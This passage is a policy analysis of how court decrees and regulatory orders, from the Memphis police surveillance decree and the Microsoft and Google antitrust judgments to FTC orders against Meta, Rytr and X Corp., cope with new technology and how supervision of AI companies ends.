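Funding explains less than might be expected about how well departments carry out reforms. During a budget crisis, Pittsburgh kept up the training its decree had required, mostly by replacing outside experts with its own staff. The city's chief legislative analyst estimated that Los Angeles spent about $300 million on its decree, but the city was still slow to put cameras in patrol cars. Tight budgets may hurt reforms later, when a department has to choose between replacing an old computer system and hiring officers.

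Cincinnati, the clearest success, had a complaints authority that kept publishing comparable figures after external oversight ended. This may have helped keep the police accountable. Without those figures, no one could call Cincinnati a success, and a department that improved just as much but published nothing would be missing from the comparison.

### What these cases cannot show

No case history shows what would have happened if supervision had continued. Pittsburgh's use of force might have risen after 2006 even with a monitor, as use of force did in some departments that were still supervised. Four organisations are also too few to separate the effects of leadership, local oversight, public data and money. Even if each of these is simply good or bad, they can combine in 16 ways, and four organisations can cover at most four of them.

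A bigger problem is that cases become well known because of disasters, as Boeing's did when a panel came off an aircraft. Suppose that 5 per cent of companies have a public disaster within three years of signing an agreement, whether or not they have a monitor. Among the companies that Gallo and colleagues studied, that would mean about seven disasters in the 134 cases without a monitor and three in the 59 with one. Someone who read only about the disasters would see that seven in ten involved no monitor and might blame the lack of one, even though monitors made no difference in this example.

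Police cases also have the opposite bias. Eight of the eleven departments Chanin wanted to study supplied no usable data, and departments that keep good records and share them are probably better run than those that don't. Walker, in a review of research on police decrees, reports that evaluations have generally been favourable, with some erosion in certain departments, but this finding can cover only the departments that someone managed to evaluate. To avoid both biases, researchers would have to list every organisation due for release in a given year, before anyone knows how it will behave, and then follow all of them.

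## When technology changes during or after an order

Courts and regulators write orders for the technology they know, but many orders stay in force for decades, during which the supervised organisation will probably replace most of its software. The old wording may then no longer cover the kind of conduct that led to the order, or may forbid something that has become harmless. Whether this happens depends largely on how the drafters defined the duties and whether anyone still has the power to change them.

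### Memphis: a paper-era ban applied to Facebook

From 1965 the Memphis police had a unit that kept files on people with unpopular political views. Activists and the local ACLU sued in 1976. The decree that settled the case in 1978 banned "political intelligence", which it defined as gathering, indexing, filing, storing or passing on information, "or any other investigative activity", relating to anyone's beliefs, opinions, associations or other use of First Amendment rights such as free speech and assembly. Other clauses banned electronic surveillance and the infiltration of groups for that purpose. The decree had no expiry date.

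In 2017 a newspaper reported that the city had a list of people who could enter City Hall only with a police escort. The ACLU of Tennessee went to court to enforce the decree, and the evidence also covered police use of social media. A police sergeant had created a Facebook account under the name "Bob Smith" in 2009 to investigate gangs. From 2016 he used it to befriend activists and, on a superior's orders, to get into a private group and find out whether its members were planning protests. Another officer had searched social media for "Black Lives Matter". Judge Jon McCalla held the city in contempt in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Opinion and Order* (2018).

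The decree's 1978 wording covered police activity on Facebook because it defined banned investigations by their subject, whatever tools the police used. McCalla explained that an officer who searches for "kill police" is looking for threats, even if the results include a lawful rally, while an officer who searches for "Black Lives Matter" is investigating political beliefs. The city argued that its purpose was public safety. McCalla accepted this as the overall aim but held that the decree banned political intelligence even as a means to another goal.

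The decree's lack of an end date mattered just as much. With a 20-year term like the FTC's, it would have expired in 1998, six years before Facebook launched. The ACLU would then have had to prove a constitutional violation, which is harder because, as McCalla noted, the city could violate the decree without violating the Constitution.

But a permanent order only works if the people bound by it remember what it requires. The police had reduced the decree to one page in a long manual, and that page did not define "political intelligence". Several officers thought the term meant spying for partisan reasons, and the police director had only a general knowledge of the decree. McCalla thought even simple training for two units might have prevented every violation. The age of the case also let the city raise a technical defence, that the ACLU of Tennessee was not the organisation that had signed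 the decree in 1978. McCalla had to examine the group's 1970s charter and board records before ruling that it was.

Some of the old wording had also become too broad. Storing information took deliberate effort in 1978, when police files were mostly paper, but by 2018 the city's cameras were storing terabytes of video automatically. McCalla wrote that the definition was probably outdated on this point. His reading of the decree also relied on a distinction between looking for information and merely receiving it, which he expected software that analyses surveillance footage to blur. He did not think this justified setting the decree aside.

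The city first asked to cancel the decree, then asked only to change it. After mediation by the new monitor, the two sides agreed on sixteen changes, and McCalla (2020) approved them in *Opinion and Order*. He refused the city's other two requests, on sharing information and on joint operations with other agencies, because the city had not shown that the facts had changed enough. He had already ruled in 2019 that the decree did not stop the city from taking part in the programmes it was worried about, such as a joint terrorism task force.

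The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Tennessee's *Amended Judgment and Decree* (2020) explicitly covers social media, undercover accounts and body cameras. Police may look at social media for legitimate purposes and use false accounts to investigate crime, but not to monitor political activity. They must delete body-camera footage of protests unless it contains evidence of a crime or officer misconduct. An investigation likely to collect information about political activity needs written approval, which lasts up to 90 days.

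The central definition is also narrower. The 1978 text covered any information "relating to" someone's beliefs or speech, while the new text covers information that police gather "due to or on the basis of" them. This solves the camera problem, because a camera that films a whole square does not select people by their opinions. It may also help an officer who watches a march and says the reason was traffic. An expert on the monitor's team had warned about an earlier draft that said "solely due to", and the final text leaves out "solely".

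The decree still has no end date, but outside monitoring was supposed to be nearly over by now. In January 2025 McCalla approved a plan to replace the monitor with two lawyers on the city's payroll, advised by three outside experts. This second stage would last up to 24 months, and the city could ask to end it after 18. Bruce Kramer, the lawyer who brought the 1976 case, objected that the two city lawyers would not be a real adversary and would see only "what the city wants to give them", according to the Institute for Public Service Reporting's *Judge Weakens Protections Against Police Spying, Critics Charge*. The ACLU of Tennessee supported the plan and can still enforce the decree, according to the group's *The Kendrick Consent Decree*.

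The handover is behind schedule. ACLU of Tennessee's *Motion for an Order to Show Cause* (2026), filed in June, reports that the city has not met the handover conditions and that the monitor is still in place. The motion asks the court to open new contempt proceedings because officers pepper-sprayed people at a protest march in March 2026. It relies on the decree's ban on interfering with protest, which has hardly changed since 1978 and does not concern technology.

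### Microsoft: the judgment stopped at the personal computer

Microsoft's competition case produced a much more technical order. Courts had found that the company illegally protected Windows' monopoly in personal computer operating systems, partly by obstructing rival web browsers. The judgment of November 2002 barred Microsoft from punishing computer makers that promoted rival software. It also required the company to document the protocols Windows used to communicate with Microsoft's servers, so that competitors' servers could work with Windows equally well. A three-person technical committee with access to the source code checked compliance.

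The 2002 Microsoft judgment listed the programs it covered, such as Internet Explorer and Windows Media Player. To allow for new software, it also covered certain kinds of functionality that Microsoft might later build into Windows. In 2007 Google complained that the new version of Windows favoured Microsoft's own tool for searching a computer's files. The 2002 list did not include any such tool, but Microsoft agreed to let users and computer makers choose a different one.

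The definition of the hardware was far less flexible. A personal computer had to have an Intel-compatible processor, and the judgment expressly excluded telephones, handheld computers, servers and games consoles. The definition was this narrow because the courts had found a monopoly only in operating systems for Intel-compatible computers, and a court can't easily regulate a market in which nobody has proved a violation. Apple released the first iPhone in June 2007, five months before the judgment was due to expire, and much of the industry's competition soon moved to devices that the judgment did not cover.

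The judgment lasted until May 2011, three and a half years longer than planned, because Microsoft took so long to produce usable documentation. In 2006 the company agreed to extend its documentation duties by two years after it had to start rewriting the material. In January 2008 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the remaining terms to match. The judgment's extension clause required a pattern of wilful and systematic violations, which nobody had proved, so she relied on a court's general power to modify an order when circumstances change. The parties agreed to a final extension in 2009.

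When the judgment expired, the Justice Department credited it with helping to create the conditions in which mobile devices and cloud services could challenge Windows. This is plausible for cloud services, because many online services depended on browsers that Microsoft could no longer obstruct so easily. It is less plausible for phones, which the judgment did not cover. That omission did little harm because Microsoft never came to dominate phones, but the drafters could not have known that in 2002.

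### Google: a search case that became an AI case

The US government sued Google in 2020, two years before ChatGPT appeared. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* recounts that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive distribution agreements, which made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. By the time Judge Amit Mehta chose remedies, many people were asking chatbots the questions they used to type into a search engine. He wrote that generative AI had "changed the course of this case", as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

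Mehta issued his opinion on remedies in September 2025. According to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025), the parties disagreed about what it meant and submitted competing drafts of the final judgment, and he signed the final text on 5 December. AI was one of the main disputes. The first argument in Google's *Brief in Support of Entry of Its Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) is that the plaintiffs' proposals on AI products were "vastly overbroad".

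The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) defines generative AI as AI that uses machine learning models to create new content, such as text, images or code. It covers products that use generative AI, such as Google's Gemini app, if their principal functions include "answering information-seeking prompts across a wide variety of topics". Google may not require a phone maker to install Gemini to get Google's app store, or pay it to refuse a rival's AI product. AI companies can also apply for some of Google's search data if they meet security standards and plan to compete with its search business.

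Because this definition describes what a product does, it should still apply if the product is renamed or uses a new kind of model. But it refers to answering questions, so it might not cover an AI agent that mainly books travel and pays bills, even if people came to use it in place of a search engine. Google could then argue that answering questions isn't one of the agent's principal functions, and the plaintiffs would have to ask Mehta to decide.

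Other definitions are tied more closely to the technology of 2025. A "device" is a smartphone, tablet, laptop or desktop computer, so the ban on bundling does not cover smart glasses or cars. A similar choice left phones out of the Microsoft judgment. Google must also share the user data behind two of its ranking systems, GLUE and RankEmbed. The judgment mentions successors to several of Google's apps, but not to these two systems. If Google replaces RankEmbed with something different, competitors may be left with data from a system Google no longer uses.

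The judgment limits Google's distribution deals to one year, so a phone maker can switch every year if a better AI product appears. Any party can ask Mehta to modify the terms at any time. He decided not to ban Google's payments for default placement but said he was "prepared to revisit" this if competition did not recover. A committee of five experts can inspect Google's source code, interview its staff and study its algorithms. It reports to the plaintiffs every three months for the first three years and every six months after that, but its members may not speak publicly about their work.

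The judgment took effect in February 2026 and runs for six years unless Mehta extends it. It can end sooner if the federal government, the states' enforcement committee and Google all give notice that it is no longer needed to restore competition. For four years after it expires, any plaintiff with evidence that Google violated it while it was in force can ask the court to put Google back under the same terms for at least another four years. If Google broke a term in 2031 and the plaintiffs found out in 2034, they could still ask for supervision lasting until at least 2038. But the court can reimpose the terms only for violations that happened before the judgment expired, so a new product that Google launches in 2033 would need a new case.

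Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department and most of the states appealed in February. An appeals court could change these definitions or overturn the judgment before anyone learns how well the definitions work.

### Meta: a review for every new product

Meta's privacy order covers all of its products, including future ones, so it doesn't depend on predicting what the company will build. The company, then called Facebook, paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier FTC order, and a stricter 20-year order took effect in 2020. Before Meta introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, it must assess the risks to users' information and record the safeguards. Changes with a material privacy risk need a fuller written report. An outside assessor examines the whole privacy programme every two years.

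This duty applied to Meta's AI products without anyone having to amend the order. It also created a huge number of reviews, and Meta has been automating them. In May 2025 the broadcaster NPR reported, citing internal documents, that software would soon handle up to 90 per cent of the company's risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complex issues. That October Meta cut jobs in its risk review team and told staff that automation had reduced the need for manual work.

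The order sets out what a review must cover but does not require a person to carry it out, probably because nobody drafting it in 2019 expected software to do the job. Automation could well make the reviews more consistent, but the danger is in the first step, where the software classifies which changes are low-risk.

An outside assessor might miss a mistake there. As a made-up example, suppose Meta makes 1,000 changes, software approves 900 of them, and five of those 900 are risky. An assessor who checks a random 5 per cent of the automatic approvals looks at 45 cases. Each risky change has a 95 per cent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all five is about 0.95 to the fifth power, or 77 per cent. The assessor would probably report that the system works. It would be better to concentrate on approvals that involve children, health or new uses of data, where errors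 are likely to matter most.

In May 2023 the FTC proposed tightening the order to, among other things, ban Meta from making money from the data of users under 18, limit its use of facial recognition, and stop it from launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme fully complied. Meta argued that only the federal court that had approved the settlement could change the order. That November, Judge Timothy Kelly ruled that he had no power to stop the agency, because the FTC's order was separate from the court's. Meta appealed the ruling.

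The dispute was still going on in November 2026, when a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge in Washington that his court, not the FTC, had exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If Meta is right, the FTC will have to persuade a judge before it can update the order for a new technology; if the FTC is right, it can start the process itself, and Meta will have to challenge the result. Both arrangements are defensible, but a sentence in the 2020 settlement choosing one could have prevented three and a half years of argument, which is a long time in this industry.

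### Los Angeles: new tools after most of the supervision had ended

The Los Angeles police decree ended in 2009, too early to cover the two predictive policing programmes the department began using in 2011. A judge kept the case open under a smaller agreement until 2013. One programme, PredPol, used records of past crimes to forecast where the next ones would happen. The other, LASER, also listed individual "chronic offenders" for officers to watch. People got points for gang membership, parole or arrests involving guns or violence, and one more point for each significant contact with police. An officer who stopped someone could therefore raise that person's score, which gave other officers a reason to stop them again.

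The decree had dealt with biased stops and gang units, so LASER raised similar concerns. But the smaller agreement covered only a few named subjects. Neither programme was among them, and the department did not have to tell the judge about either. During these years, according to the ACLU, the police no longer collected detailed information on what happened during stops, so outsiders had little evidence of how the programmes affected people.

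The Police Commission's inspector general eventually reviewed the programmes, under authority that comes from the city's charter and did not depend on the decree. Residents had campaigned against them, and the commission asked for a review in 2018. In March 2019 the inspector general reported that officers had used inconsistent criteria to choose people for the LASER lists. Of those listed, 44 per cent had no more than one arrest for a violent crime. The inspector general also found the data too poor to tell whether PredPol reduced crime. The department dropped LASER that April and PredPol a year later, citing its budget.

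A permanent local overseer with general powers could examine a technology that the decree's drafters had never considered, which is a strong argument for creating one before release. But the review came more than seven years after the programmes began, and only after public pressure. The inspector general could also only report and recommend, whereas under the decree a judge could have ordered the department to change.

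### The drafting choices

| Order | What defines the duties | How the overseer learns of new technology | Who can change the terms | What remains after the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis police | The subject of an investigation | Monitor's checks since 2018; before that, press reports and lawsuits | A judge | No end date |
| Microsoft | Named programs and some later functions, on personal computers only | Technical committee | A judge | Nothing; a new case |
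| Google search | What an AI product does, on four kinds of device | Technical committee | A judge | Four years to act on earlier violations |
| Meta privacy | Any new or modified product or practice | Company reviews and an outside assessor | In dispute | Nothing; a new case |
| Los Angeles police, 2009 agreement | A few named subjects | No duty to report it | A judge | An inspector general with general powers |

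Duties defined by function last longer than lists of products, as Memphis found. But drafters can't make them as broad as possible, because a court can punish a breach only if the order was definite and specific. Mehta rejected a general ban on evading the Google judgment because he found it too vague under the federal rule on injunctions, according to the extract from his opinion in Picker (2025), in *Antitrust*. Under the judgment, the technical committee must still alert the plaintiffs if Google seems to be evading the judgment's purposes. This is a sensible compromise, because a warning may not need as precise a standard as a penalty does. Drafters who need more certainty can add examples to a functional definition, as Mehta did with Gemini, and make clear that other products with the same function count too.

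Overseers can't respond to technology they don't know about. Memphis police used the fake "Bob Smith" account to watch activists for about a year before the lawsuit, and LASER ran for seven years before the inspector general reported on it. An order could require the organisation to tell its overseer before it uses a new tool for anything the order covers. Meta's experience suggests limiting this to significant changes, because a company that has to review everything will look for a way to make most reviews very quick. In Memphis, one notice when police switched the fake account from watching gangs to watching protests would have been enough to raise the question.

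The power to modify an order is only useful if somebody can use it in time. Judges usually expect the party that wants a change to point to circumstances it did not foresee, as the Supreme Court required in the Suffolk County jail case. This is harder to do when the order is about AI. Hardly anyone in 2002 predicted the iPhone, but everyone involved in the Google case in 2025 expected AI to keep changing, so either side could object that the other saw a development coming. Drafters could avoid this argument by setting dates for the judge to review the definitions, when nobody would have to prove that a change was unforeseen. The organisation would be less certain about its duties, so the order should probably limit how much can change at each review.

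The hardest choice is how to deal with technology that arrives after an order has ended. The Memphis decree was useful because it had no end date, but few companies would agree to an open-ended order, and the decree did little good in the years when the police had half-forgotten it. Google's four-year clause discourages the company from hiding violations until the judgment expires, but it cannot cover new conduct. A permanent body like the Los Angeles inspector general can look at anything, but it needs the power to stop what it finds. Drafters could combine these approaches by ending most duties on schedule and keeping one narrow ban in force, with a named successor to enforce it if the original parties disappear. The Memphis ban on political intelligence would suit this well, because it places little burden on the police and they will keep acquiring new tools that could be used to break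 it.

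## AI companies under supervision and how each arrangement ends

Regulators designed most of the current supervision of AI companies to address other problems, such as fake reviews, data security and discriminatory advertising. The FTC has cancelled one of the resulting orders early, another was due to end in June 2026, and a company is asking to be released from a third about 16 years early. The arrangements for the most capable models are mostly voluntary or very recent, and it is much less clear how they end.

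### Rytr: the regulator changes its mind

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the service let subscribers generate false and deceptive customer reviews. Rytr settled without admitting liability and agreed to an order barring it from offering any AI service for writing reviews or testimonials. The order would have lasted until 2044 on the agency's usual terms, but the FTC cancelled it on 22 December 2025, as Bensur recounts in *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*.

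The FTC said it ended the Rytr order because the original complaint did not meet legal requirements and the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation. If the complaint was defective, the order should never have existed, and Rytr's behaviour under it is irrelevant. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work, objected to condemning a service "simply because it potentially could be used in a problematic manner". He has a point, since a customer may want help wording an honest review.

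The burden on innovation is a broader reason, because it could justify releasing a company from its order even if the company had plainly broken the law. This reason comes from the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the FTC to review all its orders and change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation" (Hogan Lovells, *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*). In its announcement, the FTC did not estimate what the ban had cost Rytr or anyone else.

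According to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*, Andrew Ferguson had dissented from the complaint as an ordinary commissioner. By the time of the reversal, he chaired the agency and had only one fellow commissioner. They voted 2–0 to reverse the order, based on the same alleged facts that a different group of commissioners had judged in 2024.

Rytr agreed to the cancellation. General consumer law still applies to the company, and the FTC said it would keep pursuing companies that use AI to break the law. But nobody outside Rytr now has a specific duty to check what its customers generate, so it would be hard to tell whether fake reviews have increased.

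### X Corp. asks to leave

The order against X Corp., formerly Twitter, had support from both parties. The FTC first put Twitter under a 20-year order in 2011, after hackers got into its systems. From 2013 to 2019 the company targeted advertising using phone numbers and email addresses that people had provided to secure their accounts. It disclosed this itself in October 2019. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million and accepted a new order, which the commissioners approved unanimously. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022.

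Under the 2022 order, X must run a privacy and security programme, assess its risks every year and pay for an outside assessment every two years. It must report any data breach that affects 250 or more users within 30 days, and answer written questions from FTC staff within 14 days, under penalty of perjury. The order ends in May 2042, or later if the government sues over a violation. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside or, in the Alternative, Modify Decision* (2026), filed on 15 May, asked the FTC to cancel the order at once or end it by 31 December.

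X argues that the company that accepted the order no longer exists. Musk replaced the board and changed the name, and the heads of privacy, information security and compliance all resigned within two weeks of the sale. On Arlen and Kahan's reasoning, a change of owner is a good reason to end supervision if it removes the incentive for the original misconduct. It is not obvious that Musk's purchase did so, because X still sells advertising and now belongs to the same group as xAI, which develops the Grok AI model and has its own uses for personal data.

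The departures could even count against releasing X from the order. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, later told lawmakers that Musk had directed staff to do something that would have violated the order, and that "longtime information security employees" had intervened, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses*. In its petition, X denies any violation "or near violation". If Khan is right, there was at least one near violation, and employees from the old company, which X says no longer exists, prevented it from going further.

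The timing also weakens X's case, because Twitter agreed to Musk's purchase on 25 April 2022, a month before the FTC issued the order. When the FTC refused to release Scott Zuckerman of SpyFone, it said that changes the parties could have foreseen were not grounds for release. The order also explicitly binds Twitter's successors. Three senators made this point in a letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026), adding that any company could otherwise escape an order by merging or changing its name. X's best precedent is the FTC's decision to release a comics publisher that had become DC Comics, but that was in 1995, the year the agency decided to let thousands of old orders expire.

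X has better evidence on its compliance. FTI Consulting, an FTC-approved assessor, found no material noncompliance in the two years to May 2025. The order bars assessors from relying mainly on management's assurances, the fault the FTC found in Zuckerman's first assessment. Outsiders can check only part of this evidence, because X redacted parts of the petition and asked the FTC to keep one exhibit entirely confidential.

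The next assessment will cover the two years to May 2027. X says it wants the order to end before 2027, partly to avoid paying for that assessment, so the FTC would be relying on one that covers only the period up to May 2025. Opponents of ending the order cite a report that 2.8 billion X records leaked in 2025. A leak wouldn't prove that X had broken the order, but a new assessment could show whether its safeguards had failed.

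X also says its programme would continue because privacy laws in Europe, India, Brazil and California require much the same work. This is plausible, and a better argument than a promise alone. But the FTC would lose its right to quick answers, and X would no longer need an FTC-approved assessor.

In January 2026 a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of a private lawsuit over the same use of contact details. The court found that Twitter's privacy policy had told users about the advertising. X says the ruling removes the basis for the order, much as the FTC decided that the Rytr complaint had been defective from the start. The state's supreme court has since agreed to review whether the plaintiff had the right to sue, but not the appeals court's reading of the privacy policy.

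The ruling is less decisive than X suggests. The FTC complained that X asked people for phone numbers to protect their accounts and then used the numbers for advertising. A line in a long privacy policy does not obviously make that honest. X also maintains that the use was unintentional, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that users had clearly agreed to it.

X says the order has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022. Its head of privacy attributes about $15.6 million of this to lawyers and auditors and about $1 million to 13,000 hours of staff time. Over four years, that is 3,250 hours a year, or the work of fewer than two full-time employees, which gives little support to X's claim that the order diverts critical engineering resources from AI.

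The burden of oversight may also have fallen already. The petition reports more than 200 demands for information and more than 22,000 documents by mid-2023, and gives the same totals for the whole period since Musk's purchase. If both sets of figures are accurate, most of the FTC's demands came in the first few months after the purchase.

X compares itself with Rytr, but its order, unlike Rytr's, does not ban an AI product. The privacy duties also exclude information that users intend to make public. X can therefore train Grok on public posts with little interference from the order, which still protects private messages, phone numbers and precise locations.

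The privacy group EPIC and 14 other organisations (2026) argue that AI developers' need for data gives X a stronger incentive to misuse it. This is a good reason to keep the protection for private data. The senators also point out that Grok generated sexualised images of women and children without consent. That caused serious harm, but an order about data security and honest privacy claims would have done little to prevent it.

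**Free speech.** X's complaint about how the FTC used its powers is stronger. In December 2022 FTC staff demanded that the company identify every journalist to whom it gave access to internal documents, and named four of them. Khan said the agency was investigating whether the company had exposed users' private messages to them. That is a proper question under a privacy order, though staff could have started by asking which user data the company had shared. A witness from EY, the assessor that resigned in early 2023, also testified that the FTC seemed to want to influence the assessment's outcome before the work had started.

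These complaints support limits on the FTC's powers more than they support ending the order. Commissioners could, for example, require their own approval before staff ask about journalists. X proposed no such limit. Its only alternative to immediate cancellation was an end date seven and a half months away.

### Who decides on X's petition

The FTC received nearly 80 public comments on X's petition over its privacy order, according to MLex's *Public comments on X petition over US FTC privacy order* (2026). Thirteen states, led by Iowa, support releasing X from the order, and former attorney general William Barr complained that the agency had "weaponized" its privacy enforcement. The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that releasing X would look like "another politically motivated pardon" for people and firms connected to the Trump administration.

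The FTC (2026) said its commissioners would vote after the comment period closed on 2 July. *Requests to reopen* (2024), an agency rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives them 120 days from the filing of a petition. That period ended on 12 September. The commissioners do not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

FTC commissioners are also no longer independent of the president, after a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* describes. A company under a 20-year order can expect to deal with several administrations. If release depends on who is in power, the company may do better to wait for a friendly administration than to spend money on reform. A hostile administration could also refuse to release a company that deserved it.

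*FTC Should Update Procedural Rules, Avoid First Amendment Concerns*, by the technology policy group TechFreedom, proposes that the FTC deal with the petition by first writing a general rule on consent orders, which could last through changes of leadership. TechFreedom thinks the agency has too much power to force settlements, so it is not an advocate of long supervision. But a general rule would also make it harder for the agency to favour one company.

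### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta's settlement over housing advertisements defined success numerically. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, alleging that the software deciding who saw these advertisements discriminated by race, sex, and other characteristics. A judge approved a settlement six days later. Meta paid the maximum legal penalty, $115,054, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. It also stopped using a tool that found people who resembled other users, and agreed to build an algorithm called the Variance Reduction System.

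Everyone who fits an advertiser's chosen target audience is eligible to see the advertisement, but Meta's software shows it to only some of them, based on its predictions of who will find it most relevant. The new system compares the sex and estimated race or ethnicity of the people who see the advertisement with those of everyone eligible, and reduces the difference. Suppose, as a simplified example, that women are half of the eligible people but 65 per cent of the actual audience. The gap is 15 points, so the system would have to bring the women's share down to 60 per cent or less to meet a 10-point limit.

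The parties agreed on targets in January 2023, which covered most housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's announcement, by the end of that year Meta had to keep the gap for sex to 10 per cent or less in 91.7 per cent of those advertisements, and the gap for race or ethnicity to 10 per cent or less in 81 per cent. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the figures and issued five reports between June 2023 and October 2024. A judge could settle disputes about what information Meta had to provide. Guidehouse did not have to judge Meta's culture, a task that the monitors interviewed by Ford and Hess had found difficult.

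But a precise target can be based on the wrong measure. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts*, a study that tested the system with real advertisements, found several weaknesses in the settlement's terms. The terms were based on how often Meta showed an advertisement rather than how many people saw it. Suppose Meta shows an advertisement to 500 men once each and to 100 women five times each. Half the showings go to women, so if the eligible audience is evenly split, the measured gap is zero, even though five times as many men saw the advertisement. Meta could also close a gap by showing the advertisement to fewer men, which would not help any woman find a home.

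The study also found that the terms allowed Meta to apply the system only to small advertisers. The Justice Department had said it would operate on all housing advertisements, but the target counts advertisements, so a small one has as much weight as a large one. If there were 81 small advertisements with 1,000 views each and 19 large ones with 100,000 each, Meta could meet the 81 per cent target for race with the small ones alone, although the large ones would account for 96 per cent of the views. The system reduced the gaps in the study's experiments, but it also raised advertisers' cost of reaching each person.

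The parties had agreed in advance that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have said since then whether the system is still running to the same standard. The Fair Housing Act still applies, but the 2022 penalty was tiny for a company of Meta's size, so the threat of another can't be much of a deterrent. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job advertisements, which suggests that it saw some benefit in it, but it also has a commercial reason to weaken a system that makes advertising more expensive.

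The hiring gains in police forces lasted partly because officers stay for years, whereas Meta could undo its reform with one software update. Outsiders may be able to detect such a reversal without relying on Guidehouse or Meta's own reports, because researchers can buy advertisements on Meta's platforms and repeat the earlier experiments. Comparing results from before and after June 2026 would be one of the few direct tests of whether an algorithmic reform lasts after oversight ends.

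### OpenAI's promises to two states

In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California decided not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring plan after the company made several promises. These included keeping its non-profit parent in control, giving a safety committee the power to halt a model's release, and giving Delaware advance notice of major governance changes.

These promises concern who holds power inside the company. Arlen and Kahan recommend such governance changes where managers' own interests are the problem, and required board changes were among the more promising results in Gallo and colleagues' study. But a company can later rewrite its governance, which would end the arrangement in practice without anyone examining the company's conduct. Advance notice gives an attorney general time to object or go to court, but does not by itself give the power to block the change.

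### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic and OpenAI have also let outside evaluators in voluntarily. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it would give six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

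Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, because the law gives them access. METR has access only by agreement, so Anthropic could presumably let the agreement lapse, and METR could leave if it thought the terms had become too restrictive. Neither company accepted evaluators as a penalty for a proven violation, so there is no original violation to correct and no obvious point at which the evaluators' work is done.

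A company that expelled its evaluators would attract a lot of attention, which is some protection against it happening. Keeping them but limiting what they can publish would be less conspicuous. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, but without that evidence readers have to take the assessment's conclusion partly on trust.

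### Two models withdrawn for nineteen days

The US government took much more forceful action in June 2026, and ended it much sooner. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. Lawfare's October analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that such interventions amount to licensing in practice, although an executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licence requirement.

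The government does not appear to have published a condition for the models' return. In early November it was still refusing to release information about the voluntary framework, The Information reported. Anthropic may have fixed a dangerous weakness, or officials may have accepted a promise or decided the danger was smaller than they had thought. Outsiders can't tell which, so other developers don't know what they would need to do in the same position.

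Officials may have had good reasons to keep some details secret, since describing the weakness could help someone exploit it. But they could still have said what kind of test the models had to pass and who judged the result, much as the Federal Reserve did for Wells Fargo's growth cap.

### Laws that do not release anyone

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union regulate AI companies through general laws, so a company's duties don't end because it has behaved well. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to a November report in The Paypers. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July.

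The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger formal powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

A company leaves these regimes mainly by falling outside their scope. For example, New York's duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a developer whose revenue fell below that level would presumably no longer be covered, regardless of its past conduct.

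| Arrangement | Main duties | Term | What ends it | Who decides | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rytr order | Offer no AI tool for writing reviews | 2024 to December 2025 | The FTC found the complaint defective and the order a burden | FTC | General consumer law |
| X Corp. order | Privacy programme, outside assessments, answers to the FTC | Until 2042 or later | The date, changed conditions or the public interest | FTC | Consumer and privacy law |
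| Meta housing settlement | Meet targets for who sees advertisements | Until 27 June 2026 | The date | The parties, in advance, with a judge's approval | The Fair Housing Act |
| Evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Give access and allow publication, with some redactions | Voluntary | Withdrawal by either side, presumably | The company or the evaluator | Reports already published |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Withdraw two models | 19 days | No condition made public | Commerce Department | The government's power to act again |
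| State AI laws | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents | Standing | Repeal, or the company falls outside the law's scope | Legislators | Other general laws |

A standing law avoids some of the problems that end dates create. A developer has no final test to prepare for, and its incident reports don't stop just when researchers would want to know whether its conduct has changed. But a developer can't earn release by improving, and duties that apply to everyone have to be light enough for companies that have done nothing wrong. None of these state duties is as demanding as X's order, which requires the company to answer an overseer's questions within two weeks.

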